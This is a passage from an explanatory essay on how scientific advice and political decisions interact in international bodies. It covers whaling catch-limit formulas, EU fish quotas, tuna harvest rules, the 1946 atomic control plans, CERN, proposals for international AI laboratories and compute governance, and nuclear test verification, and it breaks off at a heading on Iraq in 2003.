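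The Scientific Committee could do something about the missing information. It spent more than eight years on a rule that would give safe limits even with poor data. Members tested rival procedures on simulated whale populations, and in 1991 they chose one by the biologist Justin Cooke. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, set out its central formula in the notation of the Commission's own specification. It uses three quantities:

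- P, the number of whales now;
- D, the depletion ratio, which is P divided by the number before whaling began;
- μ, a measure of how fast the stock can replace its losses.

If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. Above that, it is

3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P.

The threshold comes from an older Commission rule. Scientists thought a stock produced the most surplus whales at about 60% of its original size, and the Commission protected any stock more than a tenth below that level.

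If 10,000 whales remain, D is 0.7 and μ is 0.02, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.16 × 10,000, or 96 whales. In the population model that goes with the formula, this stock grows by 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − D²), or about 145 whales a year, so it would gain about 49 after the hunt. If the same stock had fallen to 60% of its original size, it would have about 8,600 whales, 14% fewer, and the limit would be 31, two-thirds lower. With perfect information, catch and growth would balance when the stock reached about 75% of its original size, whatever the value of μ.

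Nobody knows D or μ, so the program calculates the limit for a wide range of possible values and weights each result by how well those values fit the catch records and surveys. It ranks the results and takes the one about 41% of the way up. Surveys get only a sixteenth of their normal statistical weight, so one high count can't raise the limit quickly. If the data leave a 42% chance that the stock is below the threshold, the limit is zero, even if the best estimate would have allowed 96 whales. Better surveys narrow the range, which gives whaling countries a reason to pay for them.

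### The Commission's answer

The committee's roughly 100 members came from countries on both sides of the whaling dispute, and they backed the procedure unanimously. The Commission declined to adopt it in Kyoto in May 1993. Philip Hammond, a British marine mammal scientist, resigned as the committee's chairman but remained a member. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* quotes his letter, in which he asked what the committee was for if governments treated unanimous recommendations "with contempt". He had spent more than a third of his working time that year on committee work. He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium.

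In a reply printed in The Independent as *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. The question was fair, because whether anyone should kill whales at all is a value judgment.

The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure as finished scientific work but barred its use until governments had written a complete management scheme, including inspection, into the treaty's binding schedule. Governments had good reason to want inspectors, because the procedure depends on honest catch records and they had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches of blue, humpback and right whales.

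Delegates then argued for twelve years about observers, ship tracking, DNA registers of dead whales and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a text that would also have lifted the moratorium. It needed three-quarters of the votes but got 23 in favour and 29 against. According to the IWC, the talks were at an impasse in 2006, and it planned no further work on the scheme for the coming year.

Besides inspection, opposition to whaling itself was an obstacle. The British government opposes all whaling except limited aboriginal subsistence hunting, according to the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*. More observers would not change that position. In 2018 members rejected another proposal for catch limits but adopted limits for aboriginal hunting at the same meeting, according to the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention*.

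The Commission has never used the formula to set a commercial quota, but two whaling countries use it to set their own. Norway applies it to minke whales (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006, *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*). Japan left the treaty in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The formula can't determine the right target for stock size, and Japan now chooses its target alone. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, reports limits based on a target of 60% of original stock size, whereas the version Hammond defended would have let stocks climb above 70%.

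### Ministers and the advice on fish

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends catch limits for fish in the north-east Atlantic, and European Union fisheries ministers then set the legal ones. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the two for 2001 to 2015. It covered around 200 limits a year for 47 species, and could match about half of the 3,000 decisions to ICES advice. On average, ministers allowed 20% more than the scientists had advised, or about 470,000 extra tonnes a year. The excess shrank a great deal over the period, but ministers still exceeded the advice as often as before, in about seven decisions out of ten.

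Later figures are in *Taking stock 2024* (2024) by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns against overfishing. The newest figures come from the European Commission (2025), which isn't neutral, because it proposes the limits to ministers.

| Source | Measure | Change or result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | Tonnes allowed above advice, as a share of advice | 33% in 2001, 7% in 2015 |
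| ClientEarth | Share of limits set above advice | 48% in 2020, 24% in 2024 |
| ClientEarth | Average difference between limit and advice | 20% in 2020, −3% in 2024 |
| European Commission | Share of 2026 limits in line with sustainable-yield advice, Atlantic and Skagerrak-Kattegat | 81% |

These figures were calculated differently, so they don't form a single series. Carpenter and colleagues weighted each limit by its tonnage and counted any limit below the advice as zero excess. ClientEarth's average gives small and large stocks equal weight and lets limits below the advice offset those above it. The average could therefore be 3% below the advice in 2024 even though nearly a quarter of the limits exceeded it.

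Ministers now exceed the advice mostly for bycatch, the fish that boats catch while looking for something else. In 2024 they did so for 46% of bycatch limits, but for only 9% of limits on fish that boats set out to catch. If a boat catches scarce cod along with plentiful haddock, a strict cod limit can stop it fishing for haddock as well. ICES advises on one stock at a time, so the limit it advises for each stock doesn't solve this problem for ministers.

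### Short horizons and different aims

Politicians may set quotas above the scientific advice because the benefits of restraint come too late for them. Suppose that giving up 1,000 tonnes of fish this year would add 150 tonnes to every later year's catch. The gains would exceed the loss after seven years. A minister who expects to stay in office for three more years would see a net loss of 550 tonnes and would have to explain it to the fishermen.

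The European figures fit this fairly well. Carpenter and colleagues found that countries advised to make deeper cuts tended to get limits further above the advice. Spain and Portugal, whose shares would have fallen by nearly a quarter under the advice, got limits 37% above it. The advice would have let Finland catch slightly more than before, and Finland's limits exceeded it by only 10%.

Rivalry between countries probably adds to the excess, but most of the excess was there without it. Carpenter and colleagues quote John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, who said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". But EU members divide each limit in fixed proportions, so none can enlarge its share by arguing for a higher total. Countries outside the EU can leave the talks and set their own limits. Where they held more than a third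 of a stock, the average excess was 24%, compared with 19% elsewhere.

Rivalry seems to matter more for mackerel. In November 2025 most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission opposed an EU proposal to follow the ICES advice, although the stock had fallen below the minimum sustainable level. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) predicted severe overfishing.

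Short horizons can also explain the whaling quotas of the 1960s, when companies had expensive fleets to pay for, but not the Commission's later refusal to allow catches that its scientists considered sustainable. By then, most members no longer wanted a whaling industry, so they had little use for advice on how to sustain one. In terms of the advice-versus-delegation model, the majority's aims had moved too far from the scientists' for it to want to delegate decisions to them. Overruling the scientists helped deplete the Antarctic's large whales in the first period and spared whales in the second. Scientists with the final say would probably have prevented the depletion, but they would also have forced governments that objected to commercial whaling on moral grounds to accept it.

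In Europe, where ministers and scientists broadly agreed that the fish should last, scientific advice slowly had some effect on catch limits even though ministers could overrule it. A 2013 reform also required ministers to end overfishing by 2020, which made high limits harder to defend. Ministers missed that deadline, and the law can't explain most of the earlier improvement, since the amount by which limits exceeded scientific advice had already fallen by 2015. Some stocks were recovering by then, and recovery lets scientists recommend higher catches, which narrows the gap even if ministers don't lower the limits. Researchers at GEOMAR, a German ocean research centre, still want someone independent of national interests to set the quotas. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) draws on the western Baltic, where herring and cod have collapsed after years of overfishing.

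### Automatic rules for tuna

Several tuna commissions have tried to replace regular bargaining over catch limits with an automatic harvest rule. Members agree on a formula before they know what limits it will produce, and then adopt its results. Ozone treaty members, by contrast, negotiate each adjustment after seeing the evidence. The whale formula was an early model for automatic harvest rules, and Kitakado (2014) presented it to tuna scientists at a workshop in Sri Lanka.

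The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted its rule in 2011, when the breeding stock was at about 5% of its unfished size. The rule used catch rates and a survey of young fish to calculate a catch limit for three years at a time, and capped each change at 3,000 tonnes. The limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026. By the 2023 assessment, the stock had recovered to about 23% of its unfished size. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, which govern the rule's successor, forbid "tinkering" with the calculated limit and allow departures only in exceptional circumstances.

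The rule was only partly responsible for the recovery. In 2009, before adopting the rule, members had cut the catch limit by 20% after evidence that fleets had under-reported their catches for years. But the rule let the stock and the catch grow together, whereas members bargaining over each new limit might have raised catches enough to cancel the recovery as soon as it appeared.

The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, adopted a rule for setting bluefin catch limits in 2022. ICCAT (2022) admits that members "often had difficulties in deciding" limits from scientific advice, and that poor data had made it hard for the scientists to give robust advice. Under the rule, the first limit for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean was 40,570 tonnes, up from 36,000.

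Governments still make the value judgments under these rules, but openly and in advance. In its *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure* (2025), the western Pacific commission (WCPFC) accepts a risk of up to 20% that South Pacific albacore will fall below a danger level. Scientists then calculate what catches keep the risk within that limit. This is possible because every member wants to keep catching tuna. The whaling commission's members shared no such aim, so a formula couldn't settle their dispute.

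Neither bluefin rule has yet required a large cut. A large cut will be a harder test, because a member that rejects its quota can still keep fishing.

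## Facilities run by an international body of scientists

A country that rejects its tuna quota can keep fishing because it owns the boats. In March 1946 the American government published a plan that would have denied countries that kind of independence in atomic energy. An international agency would have owned the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and nobody else could have legally run one. Governments never created that agency, but they did create CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that people now want to copy for AI. The two proposals fared differently partly because of what each body was meant to produce.

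### Five consultants and the limits of inspection

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards for atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Three others were executives at General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell Telephone. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

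Barnard, Oppenheimer and the other consultants worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) recounts that they first looked for a way to make inspection work, with nations promising not to build bombs and inspectors checking that they complied. The consultants unanimously concluded that this offered no prospect of security.

The main difficulty with inspecting national facilities was the technology's dual use. An inspector at a reactor that made plutonium would have to work out what the owners intended to do with it. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

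The consultants doubted that able people would take a job policing others, and thought it might attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and so might not recognise a new type of factory. Worse, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

They therefore proposed to change what counted as a violation. If only the agency may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a warning sign, whatever the ore is for.

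### Safe and dangerous work

The agency would have a monopoly only on work that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material, and building the weapon. Nations and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence.

| Activity | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Safe | No contribution to a bomb |
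| Small research reactors | Safe | Too little material, and in an unsuitable form |
| Power reactors that burn "denatured" fuel | Safe if supervised | Two or three years' work to turn the fuel into a few bombs |
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Makes explosive material |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | Makes explosive material |
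| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to weapons |

The fuel for the safe power reactors would have had to come from dangerous ones, which would have produced about a kilowatt for every kilowatt the safe ones generated. The agency would have run the dangerous reactors, so it would have generated about half of the world's atomic power and become a very large electricity producer.

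Denaturing was the kind of dilution that the Franck committee had suggested the year before. Much of the boundary between safe and dangerous work depended on it, but its effectiveness soon came into doubt. The report came out on 28 March, and by 9 April General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had convened a group of the project's scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing doesn't work at all. That is broadly right for plutonium but too harsh for uranium, since most nuclear power stations today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, although an enrichment plant can undo the dilution.

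The consultants had expected to get some of this wrong, so they wanted the agency to keep re-examining the boundary. They argued that only people who did the research themselves could do that competently.

### An agency that would run an industry

The consultants called their agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would survey the world for uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build the reactors and enrichment plants. It would own all the fuel and lease it to nations. It alone would study atomic explosives, so that no government could surprise it with a new kind of bomb.

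The consultants hoped this would also attract scientists to the Authority. It would offer them a share in a new industry, whose appeal the consultants compared to that of the young airlines. Much of the inspection would then happen in the course of other work. An engineer who came to advise a country on its licensed reactor would see what was happening there, and would know more about reactors than the people she was inspecting. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority's staff in.

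A government might still seize the plants on its territory, and a UN guard could do little to stop it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. A country that seized its share would alarm the others, which would have similar plants inside their own borders. The consultants thought that country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

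The consultants were much vaguer about who would control the Authority. Its staff would come from many countries. The UN Security Council might oversee the Authority as congressional committees oversee American departments, by examining its budget and investigating its conduct. Some decisions would go to individual nations, some to the UN, and some to the Authority alone. The consultants left later negotiators to decide which, so they did not settle how far the technical experts running the Authority would be in charge.

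### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress liked him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he rewrote parts of their plan.

In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority, the spreading of plants around the world and its monopoly on explosives research. But he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, so the Authority would no longer have to own them all. Zaidi and Dafoe read the change as a way to leave mining and refining to private companies.

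Baruch's other change, which caused more trouble, was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or deliberately obstructing its work. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would give other countries time to respond to a violation as they saw fit. Baruch also said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block punishment of any country, including itself. Baruch argued that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left no time for debate. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

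Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would check compliance. The proposal kept the veto.

On 30 December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Any next step needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, so in practice the abstentions were enough to end the plan.

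### Rival explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Baruch was to blame. That September, Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that abolishing the veto would achieve nothing, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council did. Baruch had thus started a dispute over a clause of little practical value, and he could hardly give it up after telling the American public how important it was.

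Wallace also objected, more seriously, that the Soviet Union's bargaining power lay in its secrecy about its scientific progress and its uranium, and that it would have to give up some of that secrecy first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium supplies before the United States gave up any bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw.

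Baruch wasn't solely responsible for the dispute over the order of steps. When Acheson's committee sent the consultants' report to Byrnes, its cover letter already proposed that the agency take over raw materials first, then industrial plants, and explosives last. It also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. A more tactful negotiator would have brought the same problem to the Commission. Gromyko reversed the order, so that the United States would disarm before anyone had built a reliable system of checks.

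Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. They put most weight on obstacles that better diplomacy couldn't have removed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet territory to a potential enemy, and Moscow saw that as a danger in itself. Neither government wanted an agreement very badly, and by the middle of 1946, in this account, both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. American officials thought the bomb made up for their shrinking army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because Groves believed Soviet ore was too poor, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

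Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That is plausible, but there is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. In August 1945, months before anyone had written a plan, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

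On balance, Zaidi and Dafoe have the better case. Different American negotiators would probably have changed the tone of the talks more than the result. The scientists who supported international control might have helped by studying the order of the steps toward it, but in 1946 they put much of their effort into the fight over whether civilians or soldiers should control atomic energy in the United States. In 1957 governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which mostly inspects plants that others own.

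### How CERN works

CERN's founders avoided most of these problems by choosing to build particle accelerators, which were too expensive for most European countries to build alone and had no obvious military use. Early supporters of a joint European laboratory had considered a reactor, but reactors were too closely tied to bombs and to national industries.

Twelve states signed the CERN convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. Under it, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. A government therefore has little reason to spy on CERN or to worry if a rival's scientists work there.

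The member states govern through a Council. Each sends up to two delegates, normally an official and a scientist, but has only one vote. The Council appoints the director-general. It also adopts the budget, which requires a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total, though it has the same single vote as Bulgaria.

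Scientists have influence one level below the Council. A Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council on which machines and research to pursue. The committee proposes its own new members, and the Council appoints them for their scientific standing, regardless of nationality. Other committees of physicists judge proposals for experiments. In practice, governments decide how much to spend and which large machines to fund, while physicists make most of the decisions within the facility.

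The countries that pay most have more power than the voting rules give them. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine. Germany and Britain, which together paid about a third of the budget, refused unless the host countries, France and Switzerland, contributed more. The Council could easily have reached a two-thirds majority, but it waited. It approved the collider unanimously that December, after the hosts offered extra money and CERN planned to build the machine in two stages to save money.

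Foreign policy can also override scientific interests. Russia was never a member, but its institutes had helped to build the collider's detectors. After the country invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 people attached to Russian institutes lost their access. Those with posts at institutes elsewhere could stay, and CERN kept a separate agreement with an international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The big collaborations also held back the author lists of their papers for about a year because members couldn't agree on how to name the Russian institutes.

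### Joint work on technologies that states wanted

Six countries, most of them CERN members, founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear power together, but it was less successful than CERN. Its joint reactor research declined in the 1960s as France and others backed national designs that they hoped to sell, a kind of competition that CERN's physicists did not face at home.

Urenco, which enriches uranium, shows that joint ownership can work for a valuable and dangerous technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to set it up in a 1970 treaty. It is a company overseen by a committee of the three governments, and it has lasted more than half a century. But its owners were already allies, and the arrangement didn't stop the technology from spreading. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist employed by a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan,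 which used them to make material for its bomb.

### A European laboratory for AI

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have little in common except a large public budget. The psychologist Gary Marcus used the comparison in the New York Times in 2017, when he called for an international project to teach machines to read. The European researchers who in 2018 founded the network now called CAIRNE wanted a central research facility to keep talent in Europe.

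*Building CERN for AI* (2025), by Daan Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is one of the more detailed proposals for an international AI laboratory. The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI for willing European countries and close partners, and would cost roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years.

The European Commission has used CERN's name for plans that work differently. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited CERN when she announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing programme to let it support them. Groups of companies and public bodies would build and run the centres and rent out much of the capacity. Users would share computers, as they do at CERN, but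 there would be no common research programme or council of scientists to choose one.

The other plan, RAISE, is closer to a research organisation, though it is a virtual institute with no laboratory of its own. The Commission launched a €107 million pilot in November 2025 to give scientists in many fields computing power, data and training. Juijn and colleagues' version would cost about 300 times as much.

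| Plan | Cost | Site | Members | Who would govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues' laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | Europe | European countries and close partners | Member governments |
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund, plus private money | Several EU countries | EU countries and companies | The consortia, under EU rules |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Virtual | Participants in EU research programmes | European Commission |
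| Multinational AGI Consortium | No agreed figure | Open, but highly secure | States that sign a treaty | Those states |
| US-led allied partnership | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 on past trends | Highly secure data centres | The United States, its allies and companies | The partners, led by the United States |
| AI Safety Project | No agreed figure | Open | Open | Open |

A European laboratory would be the easiest of the large plans to set up, because it wouldn't require other developers to stop. For the same reason, it wouldn't control dangerous AI. It would add another, perhaps more careful, developer to the race. If it published its best models, anyone could misuse them. Keeping them secret would mean giving up the open publication that helps physicists from rival countries work together at CERN.

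### One developer for the most advanced systems

The AI proposal closest to the 1946 plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from doing so and would share the benefits. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues also revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea in 2024. They conceded that countries would have to give up a lot of sovereignty, but argued that new technologies may need institutions of that scope.

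In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the American government, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to train the most advanced models in closely guarded data centres. He argues that this would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by a single company or country. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment if it went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. Access to advanced chips would give countries a reason to join.

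Chips could be the point of control for AI, as uranium was for atomic energy in the 1946 proposals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms: large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count them, and very few companies can make them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips.

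But uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an unauthorised mine was suspicious in itself. AI chips fill data centres that serve ordinary customers, so an inspector who found a data centre would have to ask what its chips were doing, the kind of question the consultants wanted to avoid. The boundary would also move faster, because a fixed computing threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, while a bomb still needed uranium or material made using it, however much physics advanced. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

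Seizing a data centre would also be more dangerous than seizing a nuclear plant. The consultants counted on a delay of a year or more before a seized plant could produce many bombs. A government that seized a data centre containing a finished model could start using the model almost immediately, and could copy it. Placing a data centre in each major country would preserve the balance between those countries, but it would also create more places from which a model could be stolen.

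Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but nobody can yet see a similar limit for AI. If more capable systems keep bringing more power, members will always have a reason to leave the joint project and try to get ahead on their own.

Rivals would also look closely at who joined first. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, after the partnership has absorbed the other projects. China might well see that as an offer of permanent second place, which is how Moscow is said to have seen the Baruch Plan. Bringing China in at the start would avoid this, but the United States would then have to share its lead before it knew whether the project would work. Plans to control chips therefore face the same dispute over the order of steps as earlier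 plans to control uranium.

The American government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford in 1946, so it could have transferred them to an international body. The founders of a joint AI project would have to buy out the companies that hold the models and the expertise, hire their staff, or take the companies on as partners, who would expect a say in how the project was run. Belfield expects the data centre for a leading model in 2030 to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so the project would cost more than a century of CERN's budget. Governments paying that much would be unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per member state.

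### A laboratory for safety research

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023 would require much less of governments, because it would only pool resources for safety research and wouldn't stop companies from building AI. In a related proposal that year, Yoshua Bengio called for a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries to work on defences against dangerous AI.

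Safety research fits the CERN model better because rivals can gain from each other's results. If a Chinese laboratory found a reliable way to stop models deceiving their users, Americans would benefit from knowing it. An international safety laboratory could publish much of its work, and it could begin with a few countries and no ban on anyone.

The match is imperfect. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Ho and colleagues worried that a joint project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work matters most.

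CERN owns its accelerator and can run it as it likes, but a safety laboratory that couldn't afford to train leading AI models would need developers to let its staff examine theirs in detail. A developer could refuse, or agree only to the tests it expected to pass. Governments could require access by law, but the laboratory's staff would then be doing some of the work of inspectors.

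## Inspection, testing and the power to stop

An inspector can discover a violation and still have no power to end it. Five steps lead from a measurement to a consequence, and different people usually control them:

- Access: someone lets inspectors or their instruments reach the site.
- Test: the inspectors measure something there.
- Finding: someone judges whether the measurement shows a breach of the rules.
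- Decision: someone chooses what to do about the breach.
- Enforcement: someone makes the offender comply.

Nobody can inspect a country without its government's permission. Scientists normally run the tests and often contribute to the finding, but politicians nearly always make the decision that follows.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. Their governments chose and instructed them, and the Soviet team included a senior diplomat. But their task was technical, and they kept to it for most of the seven weeks.

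Underground tests were the hardest to detect. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris, but a buried one may be detectable only because it shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. To distinguish the two, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the ground outward on every side, whereas an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Seismologists therefore need instruments all around the source and close enough to pick out the first faint movement. Smaller explosions move the ground less, so a ban that covers them needs more stations.

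The Americans wanted about 650 stations, to catch explosions down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviet side proposed about 100 to 110. The British suggested a compromise, and on 21 August all eight delegations agreed on 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They expected this system to identify most explosions of five kilotons or more. They also expected between 20 and 100 earthquakes of that size each year that the system couldn't distinguish from a bomb, and inspectors might have to visit those sites.

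The experts left the most contentious matters to the diplomats, including how many visits to allow, who would order them, and whether foreigners would staff the stations. Formal negotiations opened on 31 October.

The technical agreement lasted barely four months. The experts had data from only one well-recorded underground explosion. In October the United States set off several more in Nevada, and in January 1959 American officials reported that these had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. A small correction matters a great deal because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. If a five-kiloton bomb registers 0.4 lower than expected, about two and a half times as many earthquakes could be mistaken for it. American scientists now thought the Geneva system would work down to about 20 kilotons, not five.

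Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that a bomb exploded inside a huge cavity could send out a signal up to 300 times weaker. (A 1966 test in a Mississippi salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.) Soviet scientists disputed the new data, which implied more inspections on Soviet soil. Another technical meeting in late 1959 ended with rival statements, and President Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

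Politics affected both sides. Latter was working with Edward Teller and other opponents of a test ban, who had good reason to look for ways a country could cheat on one. But the Nevada measurements were real, and a fully independent scientific body would have had to respond to them too. The negotiators mistakenly treated the first technical estimate as a fixed basis for a treaty. They had no agreed procedure for revising it, such as the ozone treaty later had, so each new measurement reopened the whole negotiation.

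### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

American scientists eventually got their instruments into the Soviet Union by bypassing their own government. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, negotiated the agreement with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Private donors paid for the American side. By July, university seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and two more stations followed.

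The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban and argued that it couldn't verify one. The stations gave its critics some data. The rock in eastern Kazakhstan carried high-frequency vibrations well, and in 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of only 10 and 20 tons, hundreds of times smaller than the Geneva system's five-kiloton threshold.

They owed this access entirely to Gorbachev, who had suspended Soviet tests in 1985 and wanted the Americans to do the same. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the American team had to switch off its instruments during the explosions. No treaty banned the tests, so detecting one would have had no legal consequence. The NRDC and the Academy had shown that the first two steps were possible, but only governments could add the other three. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, which helped them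 agree in 1990 on how to verify an older treaty limiting the size of tests.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations. Its data centre analyses the signals and passes them to member states, and the states, not the scientists, judge whether someone has tested a bomb. An on-site inspection needs 30 votes from a 51-member council of governments. The treaty has never come into force, although most of the stations are running.

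### How the IAEA reaches a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed version of the whole process. Its inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they measure, and report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments. The Board decides whether the country has failed to comply. If so, it must report this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes either.

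Detecting stolen plutonium is difficult even without political obstacles. A large plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measure it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so an honest plant could easily appear to have lost ten bombs' worth. If inspectors want false alarms in no more than 5% of the years when nothing is stolen, they have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard errors, about 132 kilograms. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it totaled at least 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs.

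Inspectors would have to cut the standard error to 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of the plutonium, to catch the loss of eight kilograms with the same reliability. They therefore supplement yearly accounts with cameras, seals and much more frequent stock checks. The choice of a 5% false-alarm rate is a judgment about how much trouble honest operators should have to accept.

Governments on the IAEA's Board have a good deal of discretion because the agency's statute doesn't define non-compliance precisely. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. In September 2005 it found Iran non-compliant, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. The difference had a technical basis, since Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years, but South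 Korea also had more allies on the Board.

The Agency's standard agreement lets the Board act if inspectors cannot verify that no material has gone missing, even without proof that a country is building a bomb.

### Iraq in 2003

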